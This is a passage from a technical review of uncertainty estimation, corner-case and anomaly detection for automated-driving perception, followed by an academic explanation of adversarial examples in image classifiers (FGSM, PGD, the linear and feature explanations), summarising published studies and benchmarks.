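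The shift has a similar explanation. The logarithmic loss effectively measures distances in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so a step from 0.5 to 0.6 has a length of 0.41 and a step from 0.85 to 0.95 has a length of 1.21. The same spread of probabilities is therefore larger near 0 or 1 under the logarithmic loss, whereas the squared loss treats both steps as equal.

According to Alamri and colleagues, whether disagreement among models counts as epistemic uncertainty depends on how the developers will use the models. If they plan to install one of five networks but don't yet know which, the disagreement is uncertainty about that choice. If they install all five and always use the average, the five networks act as a single predictor, and the disagreement is part of that predictor's ordinary entropy.

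The reply resolves the apparent contradiction between the measures, but it does not make mutual information a measure of ignorance. An even spread gets a low value under both losses, so developers who want a warning whenever the training data leaves the answer open still have to check whether their loss produces one.

### Errors that all the models share

Both splits count uncertainty as missing knowledge only when the models disagree. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this makes current methods fundamentally incomplete. They divide the expected loss into noise, variance and bias, where bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. Bias is epistemic because more data or a better model could reduce it, but models that share the same bias agree with one another even though they are all wrong.

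Worse, the bias can end up in the estimate of the noise. Suppose five networks estimate the distance to a pedestrian, and each also estimates the noise in its own answer. In some recurring situation they all return 20 metres when the true distance is 23, and the measurements have a standard deviation of 1 metre. The networks then learn a noise variance of 3² + 1² = 10 instead of 1, because their systematic error is counted as scatter in the data. Since the networks don't disagree at all, a developer who relied on the split would conclude that more data wouldn't help, even though it might correct the bias.

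Jiménez and colleagues show this with a deep ensemble fitted to an artificial curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where the noise is almost zero. Regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits its training data, keeps the ensemble from following the oscillations. The ensemble's noise estimate there is much too high, and its epistemic estimate stays low.

Existing methods also measure only some of the variance. Comparing networks trained on the same pictures from different starting points measures how much the result depends on chance in training, but not how much it would change with different training pictures.

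Alamri and colleagues do not count bias as uncertainty. They regard it as a comparison with reality, which requires knowing the true probabilities. They also describe a 2026 benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues that uses artificial targets whose correct uncertainties are known. There, the estimates of existing methods changed with the variance but only weakly with the bias. Jiménez and colleagues would call this a deficiency, while Alamri and colleagues expect it. They disagree mostly about words, since neither side claims that a car could detect a shared error from the models' predictions alone.

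### Epistemic calibration

Labelled test data can reveal some shared errors. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, uses this to define a condition for trusting an epistemic estimate, called epistemic calibration. For two classes, it considers all inputs that receive the same distribution Ψ of predictions from the models. In each such group, the actual share of the positive class must equal the average prediction:

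P(Y = 1 | Π(X) = Ψ) = mean of Ψ

Here Π(X) is the distribution of predictions for the input X. Hoarau proves that this is equivalent to requiring the variance to equal the average squared distance between the individual predictions and the actual share.

Suppose that, for one group of signs, half of the models give "no passing" a score of 0.9 and half give it 0.5. The average score is 0.7 and the variance is 0.04. If 70% of the signs are no-passing signs, the average squared distance between the models' scores and this true fraction is also 0.04, and the condition holds. If only 40% are no-passing signs, the average squared distance is 0.13. This exceeds the variance by 0.09, which is the square of the models' bias on this group, 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

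Hoarau presents the result as a complement to Jiménez and colleagues' argument. Bias prevents epistemic uncertainty from being estimated globally, but a model's estimates can be trusted locally if it is epistemically calibrated. Ordinary calibration is weaker because it groups inputs only by their average prediction. Two groups with an average prediction of 0.7 could have actual shares of 0.5 and 0.9, and their errors would cancel out.

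In an epistemically calibrated model, the spread of the predictions adds no information about the label beyond what the average provides. Among signs where the average is 0.7, 70% are no-passing signs, whether or not the models agree. The spread can still guide data collection, but it cannot improve a forecast of which labels are wrong.

Networks that share a shortcut can also satisfy the condition. In the earlier example, 95% of no-passing signs had trees behind them and 95% of 30 km/h signs had houses. If the two signs are equally common, networks that look only at the background may all return 0.95 for "no passing" when they see trees and 0.05 when they see houses. Both averages match the actual shares, and the variance is correctly zero. But every network gives a score of 0.05 to every no-passing sign in front of a house. Hoarau's definition allows this because it compares predictions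 with the share in a group rather than with the true probability for each picture. On roads with other backgrounds, the shares would change and the condition could fail.

In Hoarau's experiments, methods with similar predictive performance differed substantially in epistemic calibration. Accuracy is therefore not enough to choose between them.

### Whether the two parts measure different things

If the split works, the two parts should not simply rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this for twelve methods that produce a distribution of predictions, including deep ensembles, MC dropout and evidential networks. It reports the rank correlation between expected entropy and mutual information, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was at least 0.78 for all twelve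 methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

Some correlation between the two estimates is unavoidable because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous images, so networks have also learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between two separate estimators, the Mahalanobis distance in feature space and the uncertainty of an ordinary softmax network. The Mahalanobis distance responded to unfamiliar images but was unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about a label. They conclude that the high correlations come from the decomposition formulas and not from the dataset. However, the distance method probably had an advantage, because Mucsányi and colleagues trained only this method to detect corrupted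 images of the same severity as those in the test for unfamiliar images. The advantage vanished at the next severity level.

According to Toure and Stephens, de Jong and colleagues proved in 2026 that valid estimators of missing knowledge and noise must be correlated, which would mean that correlation isn't evidence of failure. They propose a different criterion, orthogonality, which no current method fully meets.

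Valid estimates of missing knowledge and noise can be correlated, because noisier labels are harder to learn from the same amount of data. Suppose a network estimates the share of "30 km/h" labels from 20 training pictures of a certain kind. If the true share is p, the variance of this estimate is p(1 − p)/20, which is 0.0125 when p is 0.5 and 0.0024 when p is 0.95. The labels are noisier when p is 0.5, so epistemic variance should be higher there too. This does not explain the benchmark's results, though, because the benchmark used mutual information, which is about 0.036 bits in both cases.

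A more direct test is to add noise deliberately and see which estimate changes. Toure and Stephens changed some training labels at random, which should raise the aleatoric estimate much more than the epistemic one. When they trained the whole network as a Bayesian model, the sum of their per-class values was less sensitive to the false labels than mutual information. Both measures did considerably worse under transfer learning, where training starts from a network already trained on other data. De Jong and colleagues similarly found that pretrained ensembles separate the two kinds of uncertainty less well than ensembles trained from scratch. Perception models often start from pretrained networks, so they probably share this weakness. Across all their tests, Toure and Stephens found that the quality of the approximation to the posterior mattered at least as much as the choice of measure.

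## How well uncertainty finds corner cases

A test vehicle whose camera runs at 10 frames a second records 36,000 images an hour, far more than people can label, so developers want to label the ones from which the network would learn most. Uncertainty estimates suit this task because the selection can run overnight, and a false alarm only means that someone labels an ordinary image. On the road, the estimate has to arrive within a fraction of a second, and a false alarm can make the car brake unnecessarily.

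### Choosing images after a drive

In *Criteria for Uncertainty-based Corner Cases Detection in Instance Segmentation*, Heidecker, El-Khateeb and colleagues (2024) built a selection system around Mask R-CNN, a common network that returns a class, a box and a mask for each object. They added MC dropout with a rate of 20%, ran each image through the network 10 or 100 times, and clustered the resulting boxes by their coordinates, ideally with one cluster per object.

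The system computes criteria for each cluster without using correct labels. The class criteria are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for the two leading classes. For boxes, the system measures how much each edge varies relative to the size of the box, and how well the boxes overlap with their average. It does the same for masks and also measures how much their area varies. Other criteria compare the average box with the average mask. Mask R-CNN predicts boxes and masks in separate branches, so a mismatch indicates that their outputs are inconsistent. In one example, a truck's mask was stable along one side of the cab but varied strongly where the truck met its trailer.

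Most box and mask criteria correlated only weakly with the prediction's actual IoU. Heidecker and colleagues therefore gave all the criteria to a second, much smaller model, called the decision function, which sorts each detection into one of five categories. The table shows how many detections truly belonged to each category after 10 passes on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and NuImages, a driving dataset. The last row counts objects that the network missed.

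| Category | Class | IoU with the true object | COCO | NuImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | Above 0.5 | 23,778 | 100,309 |
| Localisation error | Right | 0.1 to 0.5 | 3,213 | 9,800 |
| Classification error | Wrong | Above 0.5 | 1,714 | 4,373 |
| Both errors | Wrong | 0.1 to 0.5 | 1,189 | 3,050 |
| False positive | Any | Below 0.1, or a duplicate | 37,675 | 63,025 |
| Missed object | None | No prediction | 6,441 | 18,542 |

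Corner cases here are detections with a localisation error, a classification error or both. They make up 9.5% of all detections on NuImages. The best of five decision functions reached an F1 score of 0.5. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of targets found, and a perfect score is 1. Random guessing among five equally common categories would score about 0.2.

The decision function had most trouble separating localisation errors from false positives, partly because of how they are defined: a box with an IoU of 0.11 is a corner case, while one with 0.09 is a false positive. The published F1 scores for COCO and NuImages are almost identical in every setting, which is surprising for such different datasets and weakens the evidence that the method carries over between datasets.

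More passes did not improve the sorting. With 100 passes instead of 10, the network found 3,777 more objects on NuImages but also produced 13,409 more false positives, and F1 fell to 0.45. The highest F1, 0.58, came from a version without dropout that kept the overlapping boxes Mask R-CNN normally deletes. But this version missed 43% of the labelled objects, so its higher score covers far fewer of them.

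If the network never proposes an object, there is no uncertainty estimate for that object. The researchers could count missed objects only because they had the correct labels, and after 10 passes there were more missed objects on NuImages (18,542) than corner cases (17,223). If the only unusual thing in an image is a pedestrian that every pass misses, the uncertainty estimates give no basis for selecting that image. Developers would need other evidence to find the pedestrian, such as a LiDAR return at the same place or a detection in a neighbouring frame.

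Heidecker and colleagues also used the decision function to choose training data. They split the NuImages training set into four equal parts, trained the network on one part and ran it on the next. Every image with at least one suspected corner case joined the training data for the following cycle. After four cycles, the network performed better than one trained on the complete set, with about 6,000 (roughly 10%) fewer images. The reduction was small because the system found a corner case in almost every image, and the researchers suggest requiring at least two. They did not compare their network with one trained on a random 90% of the data, so it is unclear how much the choice of images contributed. They have yet to check whether the gain is statistically consistent.

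### Recognising unfamiliar scenes

Uncertainty about single objects is a poor guide to changes that affect the whole image, such as fog or a different country. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann defined corner cases by their low density in the training data and tested two ways to give each image a single score. They trained two evidential segmentation networks, U3HS and P2F, on Cityscapes. Both networks return an uncertainty value for every pixel.

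One way to score a whole image is to average this uncertainty over all its pixels. The other is to average each of U3HS's internal features over the image, then use a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the training images to measure how common the resulting list of numbers is. The table shows the AUROC for separating Cityscapes images from others.

| Unfamiliar images | Feature density | Average uncertainty, U3HS | Average uncertainty, P2F |
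|---|---|---|---|
| Indian roads | 99.78 | 9.51 | 70.16 |
| A2D2, another driving dataset | 99.86 | 37.02 | 18.50 |
| ACDC (fog, rain, snow and night) | 99.89 | 29.52 | 44.87 |
| Simulated rain on Cityscapes | 99.07 | 44.58 | 49.65 |
| Simulated fog on Cityscapes | 84.50 | 50.22 | 66.01 |

U3HS's AUROC of 9.51 is much worse than chance. A randomly chosen image from India had a higher average uncertainty than a randomly chosen Cityscapes image in only about one of ten comparisons. Reversing the score would raise U3HS's AUROC to 90.49 but lower P2F's from 70.16 to 29.84. Developers would have to know in advance whether average uncertainty will rise or fall on the new images, and for P2F the direction differs between India and A2D2.

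Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann explain that averaging discards the spatial pattern of the uncertainty, and that both networks were designed to notice small, coherent unknown objects, not a change in the whole scene. By a rough calculation, a sleigh that covers 5,000 of two million pixels and raises their uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.9 would raise the average over the image by only 0.002. If the borders between ordinary objects have an uncertainty of 0.5 and cover 5% of a scene instead of 10%, the average falls by 0.02. A quiet street with a sleigh on it would therefore have a lower average uncertainty than a busy street without one.

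Averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because the feature method also averages over the image. But it keeps a separate average for each feature and treats both unusually low and unusually high values as abnormal, whereas a mean uncertainty counts as suspicious only when it is high.

Feature density's near-perfect scores may partly reflect a change of camera, because the images from India, A2D2 and ACDC come from different cameras than the Cityscapes images. Its two lowest scores are for weather simulated on Cityscapes images, where the camera is the same. An unfamiliar camera is a real change, but it doesn't necessarily cause errors.

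Tests at three densities of simulated fog compare how well the fog is detected with how much it harms segmentation. The fog level measures how strongly each metre of air weakens light, and by the usual rule, visibility in metres is about three divided by this number. Mean IoU measures how well each network segments the foggy scene.

| Fog level | Visibility | AUROC | FPR95 | Mean IoU, P2F | Mean IoU, U3HS |
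|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 67.81 | 84.25 | 75.79 | 58.81 |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 87.21 | 44.82 | 73.64 | 56.18 |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 98.50 | 6.96 | 68.49 | 51.89 |

Light fog is hard to detect but reduces accuracy only slightly. Raising the fog level from 0.005 to 0.01 lowers the mean IoU by two to three points, and raising it to 0.02 lowers the mean IoU by another four to five. The researchers conclude that fog is easier to detect when it reduces accuracy more, and report correlations above 0.9 in absolute value. But with only three fog levels, almost any steady trend produces a correlation that high.

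In another experiment, they added the same fog to Lost & Found, a collection of street images with small obstacles, and measured how well the networks found the obstacles. The lightest fog, which feature density barely detected (AUROC 60.5), made U3HS much worse at finding them, even though light fog hardly affected its segmentation of ordinary scenes on Cityscapes. Its FPR95 rose from 26.1% to 45.4%, while P2F's stayed close to 16%.

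### Unknown objects on public benchmarks

The anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, a public benchmark by Chan and colleagues, covers unknown kinds of object anywhere in the scene. Its obstacle track covers any object on the road, known or unknown. The main score is average precision (AP), the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over thresholds from strict to loose.

*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best current results. Its system measures the density of features from two large networks trained on general images without labels. Segment Anything 3, a general segmentation network, then divides the image into regions. SAFe averages the anomaly score within each region and sets it to the minimum wherever Segment Anything finds road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation or sky. *LARAD* (2026) instead uses the scene's layout to judge whether an object belongs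 there. The table also includes two older systems, UNO and PixOOD, with scores from the *SAFe* paper.

| System | Anomaly AP | Anomaly FPR95 | Obstacle AP | Obstacle FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe | 95.9 | 4.1 | 95.5 | 0.04 |
| LARAD | 96.6 | 2.5 | 90.6 | 0.07 |
| UNO | 96.3 | 2.0 | 93.2 | 0.2 |
| PixOOD | 68.9 | 54.3 | 88.9 | 0.3 |

These scores leave little room for improvement. But the anomaly track has only 100 hidden test images, according to *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025), so a few images may account for the 0.3-point difference in AP between LARAD and UNO.

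The same systems do much worse on ISSU, a larger benchmark. Trained only on Cityscapes, UNO had an AP of 37.2 and 55.5 on ISSU's two anomaly tests. Its FPR95 was above 92 on both, which means that to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, it would also have to flag more than 92% of the normal ones. SAFe's FPR95 was much lower, at 20.4 and 16.9, but its AP was only 28.7 and 32.1. Obstacles on the road were easier to detect, and SAFe's AP on them was 85.8 and 93.8. Training on ISSU's own images raised SAFe's anomaly AP to between 54 and 59, so part of the difficulty comes from the change of surroundings rather than the unknown objects.

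Separating unknown objects from each other is even harder. On OoDIS, a benchmark that scores whole objects instead of pixels, SAFe does better than the earlier systems in the comparison, but its AP ranges from 17.7 to 41.7.

A detector's score also depends on where the benchmark counts false alarms. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) scored one detector on Lost & Found in two ways. Under the standard rules, which ignore everything outside the road region, its AP was 87.46 and its FPR95 was 1.81. When they counted the full frame, the AP fell to 0.20 and the FPR95 rose to 70.49, because the detector had raised many false alarms on buildings, plants and other things beside the road. A car could also limit its detector to the road, but it would first have to identify the road correctly. If the segmentation network labels an obstacle's pixels "building", for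 instance, the car might exclude the obstacle.

LiDAR makes the imbalance between normal and anomalous data easy to see. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tests its system on 1,960 scans with about 194 million points, of which 87,499, or about 45 per scan, belong to unexpected objects. The system adds information from eight cameras to an existing LiDAR detector, which raised AP from 27.54 to 35.67 and lowered FPR95 from 34.85 to 10.61. At the threshold that finds 95% of the anomalous points, it still wrongly flags 20.55 million normal ones, which is about 10,500 per scan and roughly 250 for every anomalous point it finds.

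### Thresholds and false alarms while driving

To act on an uncertainty estimate, a car needs a threshold. Suppose the developers set it so that 95% of ordinary frames fall below it. The other 5% raise false alarms. At 10 frames a second, that is 1,800 an hour, or one every two seconds on average.

The figure treats every frame as a separate event, but consecutive frames look alike, and *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) describes their segmentation maps as strongly correlated. An oddly shaped lamp post may trigger the alarm in every frame until the car has passed it. If each false alarm lasts two seconds, or 20 frames, the 1,800 frames form 90 episodes an hour, which is still one every 40 seconds. To reduce this to one episode an hour, the developers would have to raise the threshold until it flagged only about 0.06% of ordinary frames instead of 5%, and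 the system would then miss more real corner cases.

Requiring five alarms in a row removes brief flickers but not the lamp post's false alarms, because frames are correlated. If they were independent, a run of five false alarms would start at a given frame with a probability of 0.05⁵, or about once in 90 hours. The rule also delays every real alarm by almost half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about six metres. Uber's one-second braking delay in the Tempe crash was a similar compromise.

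The rarity of unknown objects makes the threshold harder to choose. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, treat a detected object as possibly unknown if its confidence is below a threshold. They choose the threshold that maximises the share of unknown objects below it plus the share of known objects above it. This sum does not depend on how rare unknown objects are. If the shares were 90% and 95%, and one in 1,000 detected objects were unknown, then out of 100,000 detections the system would correctly flag 90 unknown objects and wrongly flag 4,995 known ones, so about 98% of its alarms would be false.

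### Refusing, checking again and falling back

A classifier can return "unknown" instead of a label when its uncertainty is too high. This may be enough for sorting photographs, since a person can look at the unlabeled ones. A car whose classifier returns "unknown" for an object still has to steer around it, brake for it or drive over it. The car can slow down to gain time and treat the object as an obstacle until the classifier can label it.

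A slower, more accurate model could use that time to re-examine the scene, if the situation allows the delay. SAFe needs 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h covers 107 metres in that time. De Martino and colleagues sped up PixOOD to 75 frames a second on a computer small enough for a vehicle. However, they reached this speed with images reduced to 640 pixels in width and measured the AP of 87.46 at the full 2,048 pixels, so the two figures describe different configurations.

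Chen and colleagues propose calling a large model in the cloud only when its answer would probably change the car's plan. Uncertainty about a distant object beside the road may be high without affecting the route at all. Their system computes the cost of the best plan under cautious assumptions, J₀, which includes penalties for leaving the intended path and for abrupt control. It then samples other plausible positions of the obstacles and computes the best plan for each, with cost J. The expected gain from resolving the uncertainty is the average of

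(J₀ − J) / J₀

over the samples. Suppose the cautious plan costs 10 because an object may be blocking part of the lane. In half of the samples the car can pass at a cost of 6, and in the other half the cost stays at 10. The expected gain is then 0.2. The system calls the cloud if this gain sufficiently exceeds the cost of the call and the delay, and if the answer should arrive before the car has to decide.

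The onboard planner receives the cloud's answer as additional information rather than as a command and continues to plan, so the car can still drive if the connection fails. In the CARLA driving simulator, Chen and colleagues' method reduced unnecessary calls by 50% compared with calling the cloud at fixed intervals, and raised the rate of successful trips by more than 6%. They assume that an answer that arrives in time is more accurate than the onboard perception, which developers of a real system would have to prove for unusual objects. The method also depends on the onboard detector to flag the object. If the detector misreads the ice warning as "30 km/h" with a confidence of 0.95, the low-confidence filter does not flag it.

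When no better answer is available, the car needs a fallback, such as driving more slowly, handing over to a person or stopping at a safe place. A less reliable alarm should trigger a milder response. If there are 90 false alarms an hour, easing off the accelerator slightly each time may be acceptable, but making an emergency stop each time would not be. A car that detects unfamiliar weather over several minutes could lower its speed limit for the rest of the trip, since doing so after a false alarm would not be dangerous.

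### Whether a second network helps

Developers can also install another network for the same task and raise an alarm when the two disagree. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each network errs with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both err together with probability

p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

Suppose two copies of the two-class sign reader each misread 1% of signs. If their errors are independent, both misread the same sign 0.01% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to about 0.31%, or 31 times as often. With only two classes, the networks always agree when both are wrong, so comparing their outputs doesn't flag the error. The comparison would catch 99% of each network's mistakes if the errors were independent, but only about 69% with the correlation.

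Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, found that neural networks performing the same vision task made correlated errors in some cases. They then imitated different sensors by giving the networks up to five flat views of three-dimensional handwritten digits. This reduced the correlation more effectively, but not enough for the networks to count as independent. Recognizing digits is much simpler than perceiving traffic, so developers cannot infer from this experiment how large the correlation will be on a road.

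Correlation also undermines a common shortcut in safety testing. Testers need about 30,000 labelled examples without a single error to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.01%, but only about 300 to show that it is below 1%. If two networks' errors were independent, testers could run the small test on each network and multiply the results. When the errors are correlated, the product is far too low, so testers have to test the pair together.

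The likely causes of shared errors suggest which kinds of redundancy are worth adding. Training one of the networks on pictures from another country could help it recognize objects that the other cannot, such as yellow no-passing signs. Adding a different sensor helps with other problems. LiDAR, for example, does not depend on daylight, but it cannot read printed numbers as easily as a camera can.

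Combining sensors adds the risk that a faulty camera will spoil a good LiDAR reading. Zhang and colleagues limit this risk by letting camera images change each LiDAR point's features by at most 10% of their length. Adding the cameras raised AP by 5.65 points over the same LiDAR network without images and improved the result in 16 of 19 driving sequences. The system also outperformed the LiDAR-only network when camera images were missing, corrupted or misaligned.

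## How adversarial examples work

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered adversarial examples in image classifiers and gave them their name. For a picture x and a wrong class l, they looked for the smallest change r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l

where f(x + r) is the network's label for the altered picture and every pixel value has to stay within its permitted range. An exact solution is usually out of reach for a deep network, so they used a standard optimisation method to find approximate ones.

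"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reports finding adversarial examples for every picture tried, in every network studied. AlexNet, a leading photo classifier at the time, labelled a whole series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average change in pixel values was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Random changes of this size have almost no effect, so the direction of a change matters much more than its size. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable for people, yet the network still labeled 51% of them correctly.

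Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets. The examples would be so rare that a test set never contains one, but so densely spread that every picture has one nearby, much as every real number has a rational number nearby. Later experiments suggested that adversarial examples occupy broad regions instead.

### The perturbation budget

Most later work fixes the size of the change in advance and asks how much damage it can do. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

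maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Here L is the loss, θ the network's parameters, y the correct label and δ the change to the picture. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. Training lowers the loss by adjusting θ, whereas an attack leaves θ fixed and raises the loss by changing the picture. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label minimises the loss for that label instead.

S is usually defined by a perturbation budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The maximum norm limits the change to each value, while the Euclidean norm limits the Euclidean distance from the original. With a maximum-norm budget of 2 steps, every value in a small sign picture can change by 2, as in the earlier example, which gives a Euclidean distance of about 166. A Euclidean budget of 166 also allows a single value to change by 166 steps, which would show up as a bright or dark dot.

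Neither norm measures what people notice. Brightening the whole sign by 10 steps exceeds the maximum-norm budget five times over, although a driver would read the sign as easily as before. Mądry and colleagues call better measures of perceptual similarity an important direction for research. (An adversarial patch follows a different rule, since it limits the area of the change and not its strength.)

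### One step or many

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL measures how much the loss rises when each pixel value rises slightly. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass, as in a training step. The formula keeps only the sign of each entry. If the gradient for three pixel values is 0.3, −0.01 and 0.002 and ε is 2, the attack changes them by +2, −2 and +2. A maximum-norm constraint limits each value separately, so the attack should change even a value with little influence by the full ε. Attacks then clip the result to the valid pixel range, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

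In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' examples, shifting each value in a photograph by about one step changed the label that GoogLeNet, another photo classifier, gave it. For handwritten digits, they allowed much larger changes, up to a quarter of the whole range, because people can still easily read digits altered that much. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong labels.

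Allowing larger pixel changes does not always make a single-step attack more effective. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the method caused an error rate of about 63–69% on ImageNet for limits from 2 to 32 intensity levels per pixel. Raising the limit made little difference, probably because the gradient describes the loss only close to the original picture.

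Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π moves any pixel value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. If a pixel value starts at 100, the budget is 2 and the step size is 1, two upward steps take it to 102. A third would take it to 103, so Π returns it to 102. If the gradient changes sign between steps, later steps can move the value back down, which isn't possible with a single step.

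The loss has many local maxima, so an attack could get stuck at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The end points lay far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions, but had very similar losses. They conjecture that no other gradient-based attack will find much better maxima. They do not rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss, so a failed attack is evidence of robustness but does not prove it.

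### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker changes every value by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

ε · m · n

where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of the weights. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight of 0.001 and a change of 2/255 per value, the shift is

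(2/255) × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 1.18

If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel. When all the weights have the same size, the typical shift is

(2/255) × 0.001 × √150,528 ≈ 0.003

The aligned change is about 388 times as effective, although both change every value by the same amount.

Suppose this score is the lead of "30 km/h" over "no passing" in a linear sign reader. A lead of 1 gives "30 km/h" a softmax score of 0.73. Lowering the lead by 1.18 reduces the softmax score to 0.45 and changes the label. For a sign with a lead of 3 and a softmax score of 0.95, the attacker must change each value by just over 5 steps.

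This explains why tiny changes can fool a model when strong noise does not, and why simple models are vulnerable too. One attack raised a linear classifier's error rate at telling handwritten threes from sevens from 1.6% to 99%. The explanation also conflicts with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, because any large enough change in roughly the right direction will work. When Goodfellow and colleagues changed an image of a digit by increasing amounts in the attack direction, the model gave the same wrong label over a wide range.

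However, the calculation holds the average weight fixed as the number of pixels grows, and a network trained on larger pictures may give each pixel less weight. If the average weight were inversely proportional to the number of pixels, the aligned shift would be the same at every resolution and would grow only relative to the shift caused by noise. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested the same kinds of image at several resolutions. On one dataset, the mean squared change needed for an error fell by a factor of 15 between resolutions of 64 and 400, so each value had to change only about a quarter as much.

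In a linear model, the same attack pattern works best on every picture, but in a deep network the gradient changes from picture to picture and along the path of an attack, so repeated steps work better than one. Mądry and colleagues found successful changes that pointed partly against the initial gradient. The linear account also does not explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit.

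### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks learn such weights because they are useful. A feature here is any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

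It is robust if it still agrees after the worst change within the budget:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

Suppose this average is 0.5 for a faint texture in pictures of no-passing signs, and the attacker can shift the texture by 0.8. The average then falls to −0.3, so the texture points to the wrong class. If another feature, such as the colour of the cars on the sign, also has an average of 0.5 but the attacker can shift it by only 0.1, its average falls only to 0.4. Ordinary training rewards both features equally because it includes no attacks.

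Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features carry real information by relabelling CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For example, they altered a picture of a dog slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. They then trained a new network on it and tested that network on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

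When the wrong labels were random, the new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing. In a second version, all images of a class received the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled cats. A network that learned the visible shape of a dog would then call every dog in the test a cat. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the network must have learned something from the small changes that also occurs in real photographs of the target class.

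Some visible information may have leaked into the random version, and Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Goh that found a small leak. This is less of a concern for the second version, where the visible features are misleading. Nakkiran showed a more serious limit by constructing adversarial examples from which a new network cannot learn to classify real images. Fragile features are therefore not the only cause of vulnerability.

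Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by a network that already resisted attacks. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network, which suggests that the vulnerability comes partly from the data and not just from the training method.

### Error regions in many dimensions

Other explanations rely on high-dimensional geometry, where a small region of errors can be close to almost every picture. Suppose a network errs on 1% of noisy copies of a photograph, the noise has a standard deviation of s per value, and the edge of the error region is roughly flat. The edge is then only 2.3s from the original, while a typical noisy copy is 388s away because the noise adds up over 150,528 values. Reducing the error rate to one in a million would move the edge to only about 4.8s.

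Some theorists have concluded that adversarial examples are inevitable, but their proofs assume that images are spread widely through the input space. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* finds that real classes are too concentrated for this assumption to hold. Vulnerability still increased with resolution in its experiments, so adversarial examples remain a problem even though the assumption fails.

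Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the network's classes rather than at the images. For each class they study the set of all inputs, including meaningless ones, to which the network gives a score above 0.9. They sample this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the score passes 0.9. They then estimate its number of dimensions from the variances λ of the samples along their main directions:

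d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The value of d ranges from 1, when all the variance lies in one direction, to the number of input values, when the variance is equal in all directions. For a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, d was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. On ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every image, so a small change to a picture of a dog can move it into the set for "cat".

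In tests on 18 networks, the more robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, which also lay further from random images. Even the most robust network's sets had about 250 dimensions on CIFAR-10. These are correlations, and they may come partly from the sampling. If a tiny step is enough to reach a score of 0.9, the samples remain almost as varied as the noise they started from, which makes the measured dimension d large. The measured dimension and distance are therefore not independent evidence.

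### Features that share dimensions

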